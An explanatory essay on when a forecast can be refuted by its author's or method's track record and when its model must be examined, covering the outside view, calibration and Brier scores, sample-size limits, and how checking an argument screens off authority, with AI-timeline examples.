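# Refuting a forecast by its track record: when that is enough and when the model must be examined

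## Two ways to attack a forecast

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, or how likely it is to happen, made before anyone knows the outcome. Governments and firms act on forecasts of exchange rates, the climate, how long a building will take and, more recently, when artificial intelligence (AI) will overtake human experts. Nobody can check a forecast against the outcome until the date comes, so anyone who doubts it before then has to argue either from how earlier forecasts turned out or from what went into this one.

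Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. A neighbour warns the customer that the builder promised six weeks for each of the last eight kitchens, and each took at least ten. The customer's sister asks for the schedule and finds that the cupboards, which the builder needs in week three, will not leave the factory until week seven. The neighbour has never seen the schedule and doesn't know what will go wrong this time, but the sister does, and she didn't need to know about the other eight kitchens to find out.

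The neighbour has made a record-based critique, which uses only the past performance of a forecast's author, method or kind. The sister has made a model-based critique, which examines the forecast's data, assumptions, structure or code. A person can make a record-based critique in a minute without knowing the subject, whether that is carpentry or the machine learning in a long technical report on the future of AI. It is harder to tell when the neighbour's argument is enough and when somebody has to read the schedule.

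### Where the distinction comes from

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out the underlying idea in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), which separates singular information, evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, the style and the plot are singular information, and the sales figures of novels in general are distributional. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. One result is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their projects will take despite long experience of missing their own deadlines.

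Their explanation is partly arithmetical. A building is finished on time only if there is no strike, late delivery or freak weather, and each of these mishaps is unlikely. But if there are ten possible mishaps, each independent and with a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A planner who considers them one by one will dismiss each as unlikely. Someone who asks how long such buildings usually take does not need the list, because past completion times already include delays from strikes and weather.

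By 1981, in *Variants of Uncertainty*, Kahneman and Tversky were calling these approaches the "inside view" and the "outside view". Taking the inside view means judging a case by its own details and a model of how it will unfold. Taking the outside view means judging it by how similar past cases (the reference class) turned out, without modelling the details. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993) applied the distinction to business decisions and blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view, which ties predictions to plans and scenarios.

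Their main illustration was one of Kahneman's own projects, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) reproduces their account in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school course in judgment and decision making under uncertainty. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how many months they needed to finish a complete draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to think of other teams that had started a curriculum from nothing, and to say how they had fared from a comparable stage. The expert said that about 40 percent had given up, and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He could not think of anything that made this team better than those, and if anything thought it slightly below average. The team dropped the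 subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

The expert had given an optimistic estimate too. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that until the question came up, the man had never connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for his own. Kahneman also faults the forecast's reasoning, because the team had extrapolated from the two chapters it had already written, which were easier than the others and were written when enthusiasm was highest. A careful critic could have correctly challenged the two-year estimate on those grounds that same afternoon, but probably would not have arrived at eight years. Much of the delay came from divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies, which the critic could not have discovered by studying the syllabus.

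The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The reference class came from one man's memory, and the figures differ between tellings. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1981 version, the team's estimates run up to three years, *most* of the other teams fail, and the successful ones take five to nine years, with a median of seven. The team's own estimate is far too low in every version, so the lesson holds, but "most" and "about 40 percent" are quite different odds for somebody deciding whether to go on. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy here "surely a fluke" and does not want it counted in the method's favour. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, describes an experiment that gives better support. On average, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the experimenters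 asked about earlier essays, the average answer was also one day before, so the students had the right number but did not use it in their predictions.

Robin Hanson's *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) cites Kahneman and Lovallo's judgment that, with equal skill on both sides, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Hanson then asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of looking up how long similar ones took. In the original work, Kahneman and Tversky were more cautious. They thought many prediction problems are essentially unique, with little or no distributional information available, and gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia. Predicting when a new technology will arrive looks much like the leukemia case.

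They suggested a partial remedy for projects too different to compare by cost, which was to compare them by cost *overrun* as a percentage of the budget. A bridge and a radar system have little in common, but somebody set a budget for each, and the overrun measures how realistic that budget was. This compares forecasts rather than projects. A record-based critique also takes the outside view of the forecast itself. Even if the event has never happened before, people may have predicted it many times.

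### How "outside view" widened

The phrase later became popular in the online communities that argue about AI, where it picked up other senses. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, describes two of them. Some people use the phrase to contrast an opinion they formed alone with one that also takes other people's disagreement into account. Others use it to contrast the first-person and third-person perspectives on a problem.

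Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, went much further. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, drew up two lists from his memory of hundreds of conversations. Under "outside view" he had heard people put:

- reference class forecasting, which computes a probability from how often similar events occurred
- extrapolating a trend
- averaging several methods with intuitive weights
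- correcting for a supposed bias
- deferring to a large group, such as experts or markets
- distrusting a claim because it sounds weird
- citing a low prior probability, sometimes from raw intuition

Under "inside view" he had heard:

- having a detailed mechanical model, or having any model at all
- deferring to a few trusted people
- imagining a situation closely and consulting one's intuition
- extrapolating a trend *with* an argument for why that trend is the right one
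- drawing on expertise in the subject

Ajeya Cotra's timelines model, usually called Bio Anchors, is on both lists. It estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation that a transformative AI needs. Kokotajlo could see why people put it on both, since it looks like an inside view compared with extrapolating economic growth, and like an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The label therefore depends on what the speaker is comparing the model with, and a listener learns little from it about how good the model is.

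Kokotajlo's main complaint was that "outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, and that other methods now borrow that technique's credibility by using the same name. When he asks people what they mean by calling a forecast unlikely "on the outside view," sometimes they have a dataset, and sometimes they just think the forecast sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. He proposed that people stop using both phrases and name the technique they used. He didn't object to the techniques themselves, and thought every item on both lists was sometimes useful.

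He also opened the post with an example of the reasoning he objected to. Someone had argued that because nobody has ever seen an AI take off, meaning rapidly surpass human ability, any attempt to understand takeoff must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work far better if there had been past takeoffs to look at.

Some readers liked the post but rejected its proposal. A critical review beneath Kokotajlo's post objected that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that nobody should give up those words. The reviewer found the distinction useful in practice and wanted a milder rule, that people should say which meaning they intend and ask others which they intend. Kokotajlo called that rule very sensible but stood by the stronger one. Another reader agreed that "outside view" had made some arguments sound stronger than they were,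 but kept using the terms. This reader thought that everything on the outside list involves looking for patterns and everything on the inside list involves looking at mechanisms. In this reader's view, neither label need imply praise, and keeping track of the difference helps one see what an argument is meant to do.

One could extend this defence by saying that deferring to experts treats a question as one of the many on which experts were right, and that distrusting weird claims treats a claim as one of the many weird ones that came to nothing. That may be so, but a class gives no frequency until someone has counted its cases. The contrast between patterns and mechanisms is worth keeping because it separates the neighbour from the sister, but Kokotajlo's demand still applies to the neighbour's side of that contrast. A critic who says that a forecast is unlikely "on the outside view" still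 has to say which past cases they mean, how many there were, and how they came out.

### Whose record is it?

The critic also has to say what the record belongs to. Suppose an economist enters the growth in spending on computer chips into a spreadsheet and concludes that AI will do most office work by 2032. Four different records might count against her forecast.

- **A person.** She has published ten dated predictions about technology, and seven of them failed.
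- **A method.** Analysts who extrapolated spending in other industries mostly got the timing wrong.
- **A particular model.** An earlier run of this same spreadsheet gave figures for 2025 that were twice too high.
- **A kind of claim.** People have been announcing the end of office work for decades.

Any of these records can be bad while the others are good. A careless pundit can use a well-tested model, and an excellent forecaster can try a method that has never worked. The economist did not make the old announcements about office work, and may have spent her career arguing against them. A new model has no record, so the critic must rely on the record of its author, its method or the kind of claim it makes, and argue that this record applies to the model. The record for a kind of claim usually includes the most past cases, but they resemble the new forecast least, so choosing the reference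 class is a separate problem.

### Undercutting and rebutting

A track record can count against a forecast in two ways, whatever the record belongs to. The philosopher John Pollock gives the standard account of both in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion but new information can oblige a person to give the conclusion up. Suppose that everyone has seen only white swans and infers that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not. His word is a reason to think the conclusion false, which Pollock calls a rebutting defeater. Then Simon, whom everyone trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason for believing Herbert without giving any reason to think his claim about swans is false. Herbert could still be right by accident.

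A critique of the model can undercut a forecast, and a critique of the record can rebut one, although Simon's remark about Herbert, which undercuts, looks like a record-based critique. If the customer's sister had read the schedule and found only that the builder added up the wrong column, she would have undercut the six-week forecast, but the kitchen might still take six weeks. The neighbour's record does more than undercut. If four of the eight kitchens had taken three weeks and four had taken twelve, the customer would learn to ignore the builder's promises but would learn little about whether this kitchen will be late. In fact all eight ran over. Errors that lean so heavily one way are evidence for a rival forecast of ten weeks or more, so the record also rebuts the builder's forecast.

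A critic with a bad record in hand can therefore draw any of three conclusions, and they need different amounts of evidence.

Saying that a forecast gives no reason to believe its prediction undercuts the forecast completely. This is true only if similar forecasts come true no more often than they would if the author had paid no attention to the subject. Even then, the objection removes only the support the forecast added, and people keep whatever other grounds they had.

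Most track records support giving a forecast less weight. Kahneman and Tversky describe a publisher whose first impressions of manuscripts have been unrelated to sales. That publisher should predict average sales for every book. If the impressions had predicted sales perfectly, the publisher should follow them. Ordinarily the record is somewhere in between, and the prediction should fall between the average and the impression, closer to the average if the impressions have been less accurate.

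Calling a forecast false requires evidence that something else will happen, such as past errors that all lean one way or a delivery due after the predicted completion date. Critics often call a forecast false when their evidence only gives a reason not to trust it. Suppose a forecaster said that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, then by 2020, and now says 2035. The two failures are a fair reason to stop trusting the forecaster's dates, but they do not show that 2035 is wrong.

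## How much a track record says about the next forecast

When a forecaster has gotten two dates wrong, how much less to trust the third depends on how sure the forecaster claimed to be, how hard the questions were, and how many other forecasts are on record. Statisticians and meteorologists have developed methods for measuring all three. These methods work best on forecasts that come with a probability, such as "a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow".

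### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives a 70 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. A calibration curve shows this by grouping her forecasts by probability and plotting each group's stated probability against the share of events that happened. Perfect calibration would put the curve on the diagonal. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) plots these curves for three language models and for the combined forecast of users on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The Metaculus curve stays close to the diagonal, while all three models are overconfident when they give probabilities between 30 and 70 percent.

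Calibration alone is cheap. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by a grant-making organisation, gives the example of someone who assigns 50 percent to heads on every toss of a fair coin. A useful forecaster must also give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. The usual measure that covers both is the Brier score:

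Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, points out that a score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50 percent to every question.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of five events a 90 percent chance and only two happen. Each hit adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each miss adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so her average squared error is 0.49, far worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. If 90 percent of such forecasts came true over a long run, she would average 0.09.

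MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, splits the score into three parts. With signs arranged so that lower is better, they are:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened. The forecaster can't change this term. Resolution is the credit she gets for separating likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability she gave and the share of events that happened in each group of forecasts, averaged over the groups.

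### Why a score needs a baseline

Because of the uncertainty term, a score means little without a baseline, a simple rival forecast that a method must beat to show skill. One baseline is to always state the long-run frequency, which scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. A forecaster who scores 0.12 has beaten this baseline in the wet place but done worse than it in the dry one. A common skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's, which is positive only if the forecaster beat the baseline. Even with a baseline, MacKay warns, there is no fair way to compare scores from sets of events that happen at different rates.

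*The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) describes the classic case in detail. In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6 percent were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2 percent of the time.

Finley could still predict tornadoes better than chance. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 tornado predictions, compared with about two expected if he had made those predictions at random. If he had said "28 percent" instead of "tornado" and "0.9 percent" instead of "no tornado", his Brier score would have been 0.0153, about 14 percent better than the 0.0179 from quoting the average frequency every time. This slightly overstates his skill, since nobody knew those frequencies until the season was over. Finley's mistake was to state his forecasts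 as certainties. A critic who concluded from Gilbert's comparison that they were worthless would have rejected the best tornado warnings available at the time.

### What a hit rate leaves out

Most public forecasts about AI come without probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its writers publicly grade them a year later, which few commentators do. Through the 2026 edition, they had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Their hit rate was 48 percent, or 57 percent if each partial hit counts as half.

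The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists 69 past predictions with their verdicts, and 33 were hits. It is hard to say whether that is good, because none of the predictions carries a probability. If the forecasters gave each one an even chance, they were almost perfectly calibrated. If they were 90 percent sure of each, they should have had about 62 hits, and their Brier score is a poor 0.43 (counting partials as misses). If they gave each one 20 percent, picking bold predictions because they would be interesting if true, they should have expected about 14 hits and got more than twice that.

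The writers argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of their predictions are of "low base-rate events", such as a particular acquisition collapsing. Some are, but the correct predictions also include several that not much would change: that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, that Nvidia's challengers would not significantly weaken its position, and that global AI governance would get little further than voluntary commitments. There is an outside check for only one year. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 forecasters guessed how many of that year's eight predictions the writers would mark as true. Their median was about four, and the answer was five. The forecasters therefore thought that year's predictions were about as hard, on average, as calling coin tosses, and the report did slightly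 better than they expected.

The hit rate also depends on how the forecasts are graded. In 2021 the writers predicted that small hybrid models would match the best image-recognition accuracy with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They counted this as a hit when a model scored 89.53 percent, against 90.88, with about a fifth of the parameters. They publish their reasons, so anyone can object to a grade. Counting every partial hit as a full hit would raise the rate from 48 to 67 percent.

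The writers say their misses are mostly about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. It was fair to count this as a miss because the prediction had a deadline. But someone judging their next prediction would also want to know that they tend to be early, which the 48 percent figure doesn't show.

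### From the record to the next claim

The forecaster in the earlier example gave 90 percent to five events, and three of them did not happen. She now gives 90 percent to a sixth. How much should we trust this forecast, given her record?

Bayes' theorem gives an answer, but only to someone who has said what other kinds of forecaster she might be. Suppose half of such forecasters are calibrated, so that their 90 percent claims come true 90 percent of the time, and for the other half such claims come true 50 percent of the time. The probability of getting her exact run of two hits and three misses is:

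- from a calibrated forecaster, 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.00081
- from one of the others, 0.5² × 0.5³ = 0.03125

The two groups are the same size, so the chance that she is calibrated is 0.00081 / (0.00081 + 0.03125), or about 2.5 percent. The chance that her next "90 percent" claim comes true is then 0.025 × 90 percent plus 0.975 × 50 percent, or about 51 percent. Five resolved claims are enough to show that the sixth carries almost no information. They give no reason to bet against it, however, so the critic has undercut the forecast but not rebutted it.

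The result changes if the record stays the same but the bad half's 90 percent claims come true only 10 percent of the time, as they might for people who predict a breakthrough every year. Such a forecaster would produce her run with probability 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.00729. The chance that she is calibrated is then 10 percent, and the chance that her next claim comes true is 0.1 × 90 percent plus 0.9 × 10 percent, or 18 percent. The same five outcomes now rebut the claim, with odds of more than four to one against it.

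She is more likely to be calibrated here than before, 10 percent against 2.5 percent, because someone who is nearly always wrong would rarely get two forecasts in five right. Her claim should still count for much less, because if she isn't calibrated, she is nearly always wrong.

Two critics can therefore agree on every grade and still disagree about whether the next claim is a toss-up or a likely failure. The record gives them some help, since two hits in five are about four times as probable from a forecaster who is right half the time as from one who is right a tenth of the time. To justify the 18 percent estimate, a critic needs other evidence that forecasters like this one are nearly always wrong. That evidence usually comes from other forecasters' records, and it is easy to pick the embarrassing ones. The share of forecasters assumed to be calibrated at the start matters less than one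 might expect. Even if it were nine in ten, this forecaster's record would lower the next claim's probability to about 58 percent.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, tested how well past accuracy predicts later accuracy among 326 volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency. On three measures of accuracy, the correlation between a person's results on the first 94 questions to resolve and on the remaining 94 was between 0.36 and 0.40. This suggests that someone one standard deviation above average in the first half would be about 0.4 standard deviations above average in the second. Some of the difference between forecasters therefore persists, but even after 94 questions, more than half of a forecaster's apparent lead or deficit can be expected to disappear.

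Shorter track records predicted later accuracy less well. Even so, once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted it better than tests of intelligence and thinking style did. But "performance" included how often people forecast, and until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted later accuracy better than the accuracy of those forecasts did.

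### When several misses are one mistake

The calculation for the three misses, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, is right only if the misses were independent. Suppose she had predicted that three companies would each launch a product by December, and all three products needed a new chip that she expected in the spring. The chip was late. If the three claims must all come true or all fail, the three misses count as roughly one. The chance that a calibrated forecaster misses all three is then 0.1 instead of 0.001, and for somebody who is right half the time it is 0.5 instead of 0.125.

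If the two hits are kept, the probability of her record is 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 if she is calibrated and 0.5³ = 0.125 if she is not. The chance that she is calibrated rises from 2.5 percent to 39 percent, and her next claim has about a 66 percent chance of being true. If anybody would have predicted the hits, a fair critic should drop them too, leaving a single miss. The chance that she is calibrated is then 17 percent, and the claim has about a 57 percent chance of being true.

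The State of AI Report's list may contain a real pair of this kind. In 2021 the report predicted that a large company would buy at least one of five named AI-chip start-ups. In 2022 it predicted that a high-profile chip start-up would shut down or sell itself for less than half its last valuation. Both predictions failed, and both seem to rest on the idea that Nvidia's smaller rivals could not stay independent for much longer.

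Partial dependence does a lot of damage as well. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which is about people rating the answers of AI systems, uses a standard formula for the variance of an average when every pair of observations has correlation ρ. It implies that n forecasts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred forecasts are worth about nine, and no number of them can be worth more than ten. Forecasts about AI made in the same year tend to share assumptions about money, chips and the pace of research, so a long list of them may be a short record.

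A shared cause does not always excuse the misses. If the sixth claim also needs the late chip, the failure of that assumption bears directly on it, and 66 percent is far too high. The supposed advantage of judging by the record is that a critic can count misses without reading the model, but someone has to examine the reasoning to know how many separate mistakes those misses represent and whether the new forecast repeats one.

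### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster's claims are supposed to come true at rate p₀ and a critic suspects that the real rate is p₁. By the usual convention, the critic accepts a 5 percent risk of condemning a forecaster who really does achieve p₀, and wants an 80 percent chance of catching one who achieves only p₁. The number of independent, resolved claims needed is approximately

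n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

It takes about 7 claims to distinguish 90 percent accuracy from 50 percent, and about 170 to distinguish 70 percent from 60. A handful of failures can therefore expose somebody who is wildly overconfident, which is why the neighbour needed only eight kitchens, but it can't distinguish a fairly good forecaster from a mediocre one. The State of AI Report's breakdown by topic gives investment predictions a score of 38 percent and industry predictions 75 percent. But there were only four investment predictions, and turning one miss into a hit would have raised their score to 63 percent.

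Probabilities contain more information than hits and misses, and Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls counting successes "extremely inefficient" as a way to compare forecasters. Even when probabilities are scored, a worse forecaster can win by luck. MacKay imagines a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off, competing with one who knows the true probabilities, on events that are close to even bets. Being 10 points off adds an average of 0.01 per question to the Brier score, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.1. Averaging over 100 questions shrinks the effect of luck to 0.01, the same size as the penalty, so the worse forecaster still wins 16 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent over 400 questions.

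Picking the best forecaster out of a crowd is harder still. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won. The best contestants give nearly the same answers and so get nearly the same score, while a few of the many slightly worse ones score better because their errors happen to lean towards what occurred. The effect is weaker if even the best contestants make sizeable errors, and Aldous concedes that real forecasters read the same news, so their errors aren't independent like those in his simulation. The result is still a reason to be careful with a pundit who called the last crisis, because one of many pundits could have done so by luck.

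*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, found that with 100 questions a fairly large gap in skill reached statistical significance less than half the time. A reader who asked whether a gap that 100 questions can't reveal matters was told that a forecaster who is consistently off by 10 points is meaningfully worse, and that standard tests struggle to detect even that. Smaller gaps require far more predictions. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, estimates that it would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to detect the small edges the agents are expected to have over the market's consensus.

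A small sample can also make two forecasters look equal. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticises a study that used 31 questions to argue that a crowd of language models forecast as well as a crowd of people. The study counted two groups as equally good if their Brier scores differed by less than 0.081. The human crowd scored about 0.19, so someone who scored 0.25 by answering 50 percent to every question would have counted as equally good.

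### Why long-range forecasters rarely have a record

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest using 100 or more questions that resolve within months to get reliable scores, but note that not every tournament can offer them. Forecasts ten or twenty years ahead cannot resolve that quickly. A person who made 17 ten-year forecasts every year would need nearly two decades to have 170 of them resolved. She could instead make all 170 at once and wait ten years, but then a single surprise, such as a war or a financial crash, could make dozens of them wrong.

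Old forecasts might fill the gap, so Open Philanthropy looked for them and commissioned a new study of long-range ones, but the results were hard to learn from. Some forecasts were precise enough to grade, like one from 1980 that put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, but many were too vague. In 1964 forecasters expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991, and whether they were right depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Others were precise, but the statistics needed to check them no longer existed in the right form. Hardly any came with a probability, and few could be compared with a baseline. In most cases nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

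The psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of expert political judgment avoided most of these faults, with carefully worded questions that reached up to 25 years ahead. But when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. Someone who attacks a forecast of human-level AI in 2040 on its author's record has weaker evidence, because the resolved claims are usually few, most of them looked only a year or two ahead, and some were about other subjects, where success or failure may not carry over to AI.

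## When checking the argument makes the record unnecessary

Even forecasters without a long record often publish their reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that a forecaster's past mistakes mostly stop mattering once a reader has followed the reasoning and found nothing wrong with it.

### Authority and argument

Yudkowsky starts with two pairs of speakers. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes. Each makes an equally surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. Their listener, Arthur, thinks Barry's claim is 90 percent likely to be true and Charles's 10 percent. In the second pair, David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David explains his in detail, with references, while Ernie's explanation needs several leaps of faith, though he says it is the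 best he can give. Arthur thinks David's claim is 90 percent likely to be true and Ernie's 10 percent.

Arthur then asks for whatever he didn't hear the first time. Barry and Charles both give full technical cases, which are equally good, and the references check out. David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials. If Arthur can follow the technical material, Barry should now have hardly any advantage over Charles, because hearing their arguments makes their credentials nearly irrelevant. But David should keep his large advantage over Ernie, since their arguments still matter after Arthur learns their credentials.

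Probability theory explains this asymmetry through screening off, in which knowing one piece of evidence makes another irrelevant. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for 10 percent of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90 percent of the time while it is on. Somebody who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. If they already know that the sprinkler is on, they should say 90 percent, and learning that it is night doesn't change this, because the night is only evidence about whether the sprinkler is on.

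An expert's belief is connected to the truth by a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come across those arguments and form their beliefs. Someone who knows only what the expert believes has to reason backwards, from the belief to arguments they haven't seen, and from those to the truth. Someone who has the argument in front of them can skip the first step:

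P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The left side is the probability that the claim is true given both the argument and the expert's belief. The right side is the probability given the argument alone. A track record shows how reliably a person's beliefs follow good arguments, so a reader who has checked the argument directly doesn't need the record to judge the claim. Once the sister in the kitchen example knows that the cupboards will leave the factory in week seven, the builder's other eight kitchens add nothing to the case against finishing in six weeks. She might still use them to estimate how late he will be.

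### What the equation requires

The equation holds only if the reader understands the argument. To anyone else, as Yudkowsky says, a technical case is impressive noise, and how far to believe it depends on who is making it. The reader also needs the whole argument, including every inference and any authorities the author relied on, and the author must not have left out any counterevidence.

Yudkowsky concedes that these conditions never hold perfectly. An expert is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a reader can't make up for an author's ignorance of it by studying the evidence the author did consider. Judging whether one step follows from another may also take intuitions that need thirty years of experience. He would therefore give a claim about probability slightly more credence coming from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a major book on the subject, than from himself.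 But he has also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and on that point the algebra settles the matter. (People have since argued over how far to defer to Yudkowsky.)

Robin Hanson replied beneath the post that hardly any arguments meet the conditions. He said that people present a full case to a sizeable audience able to understand it only in a few technical fields, and even there few bother. They often present only a small part of what persuaded them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people usually defer too much when they could at least partly evaluate the arguments. He made an exception for global warming, where there are so many relevant observations that someone checking them alone would do even worse than someone choosing whom to trust.

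Hanson's objection is serious for forecasts. Suppose an economist's spreadsheet gives a date of 2032, but she believes that date mainly because of private conversations with engineers. Checking the spreadsheet may refute her published argument, but it doesn't test her main reasons for the date. Whether or not a reader finds an error, her record still carries information because it reflects all her reasons, including the ones she never wrote down.

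When a blogger at Econlib (2008) argues with better-informed people, he grants that they have read more and asks what *he* would conclude if he had read everything they have. An expert who answers "probably what you think now" has admitted that the extra reading isn't decisive. It is a good question, but the blogger has to trust the expert's answer, so he is still relying on authority.

### What a clean check is worth

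Since readers meet these conditions only partly, screening off comes in degrees. Let r be the chance, judging from the record alone, that an argument is sound, and let d be the chance that a check would catch a flaw if there were one. Assume that a sound argument always passes the check. An unsound one passes with probability 1 − d. If the check finds nothing, Bayes' theorem raises the chance that the argument is sound from r to

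r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − d))

For two authors, one with a poor record (r = 0.2) and one with a fair record (r = 0.6), this gives:

| | Poor record | Fair record |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20% | 60% |
| Clean check, d = 0.8 | 56% | 88% |
| Clean check, d = 0.99 | 96% | 99% |

After an argument passes the nearly perfect check, its chance of being sound differs by only 3 percentage points between the two authors, and a reader can ignore their records. After the check that catches four flaws in five, the difference is still 33 points, compared with 40 at the start, so most of the record's influence remains. A clean check multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 1 / (1 − d), where d is the share of flaws the check catches, whoever wrote the argument. The better author's odds are therefore six times the other's both before and after the check, and the record stops mattering only when both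 chances get close to 100 percent.

The formula treats every argument as either sound or unsound, although many models contain errors that hardly affect the answer. It also uses the same d for both authors, even though a careful author has probably removed the obvious errors and left only subtle ones. And d has to cover omissions, so it will be low wherever Hanson is right that authors don't state their main reasons.

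The assumption that sound arguments always pass matters. Suppose that the checker wrongly finds a flaw in one sound argument out of ten, that d is 0.8, and that 95 percent of this author's arguments are sound. If the checker reports a flaw, there is still about a 70 percent chance that the argument is sound. A good record is therefore a reason to check the reported flaw before dropping the forecast.

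A sound argument can also end in a probability, and an unsound one can have a true conclusion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report calculates the chance of an event, it gives that chance only on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

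Suppose an argument, if sound, gives an 80 percent chance that AI will do most office work by 2032, and that without it the reader would say 30 percent. After a clean check with d = 0.8, the reader should say about 58 percent if the author has the poor record and 74 percent if the author has the fair one. The two estimates are closer together here because the reader returns to 30 percent, not to zero, if the argument fails.

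The correction is largest for forecasts that claim near-certainty. Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

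### How well readers find flaws

Few people know their own d, and feeling convinced is a poor guide to it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky when he was young and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who variously traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor's tsunamis. Each theory seemed practically proven, but at most one of the four could be right, so at least three false arguments had passed his check.

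Alexander concluded that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, his being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true. In the formula, that means d = 0 and the result is r. On ancient history he now accepts what the professors say, although he trusts his own reasoning on most other subjects.

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, goes much further and argues that on almost any question, people should give their own view no more weight than that of any one equally capable person. He gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must put people out of work, then discovers that economists are divided about it. The economists know the introductory argument too, and presumably know something else that the student doesn't. Lewis asks people who dismiss experts for their poor predictions, "How are you better?"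 Unless the critic has predicted better in the same field, the experts' bad record shows at most that they predict no better than the critic, and they probably still know more.

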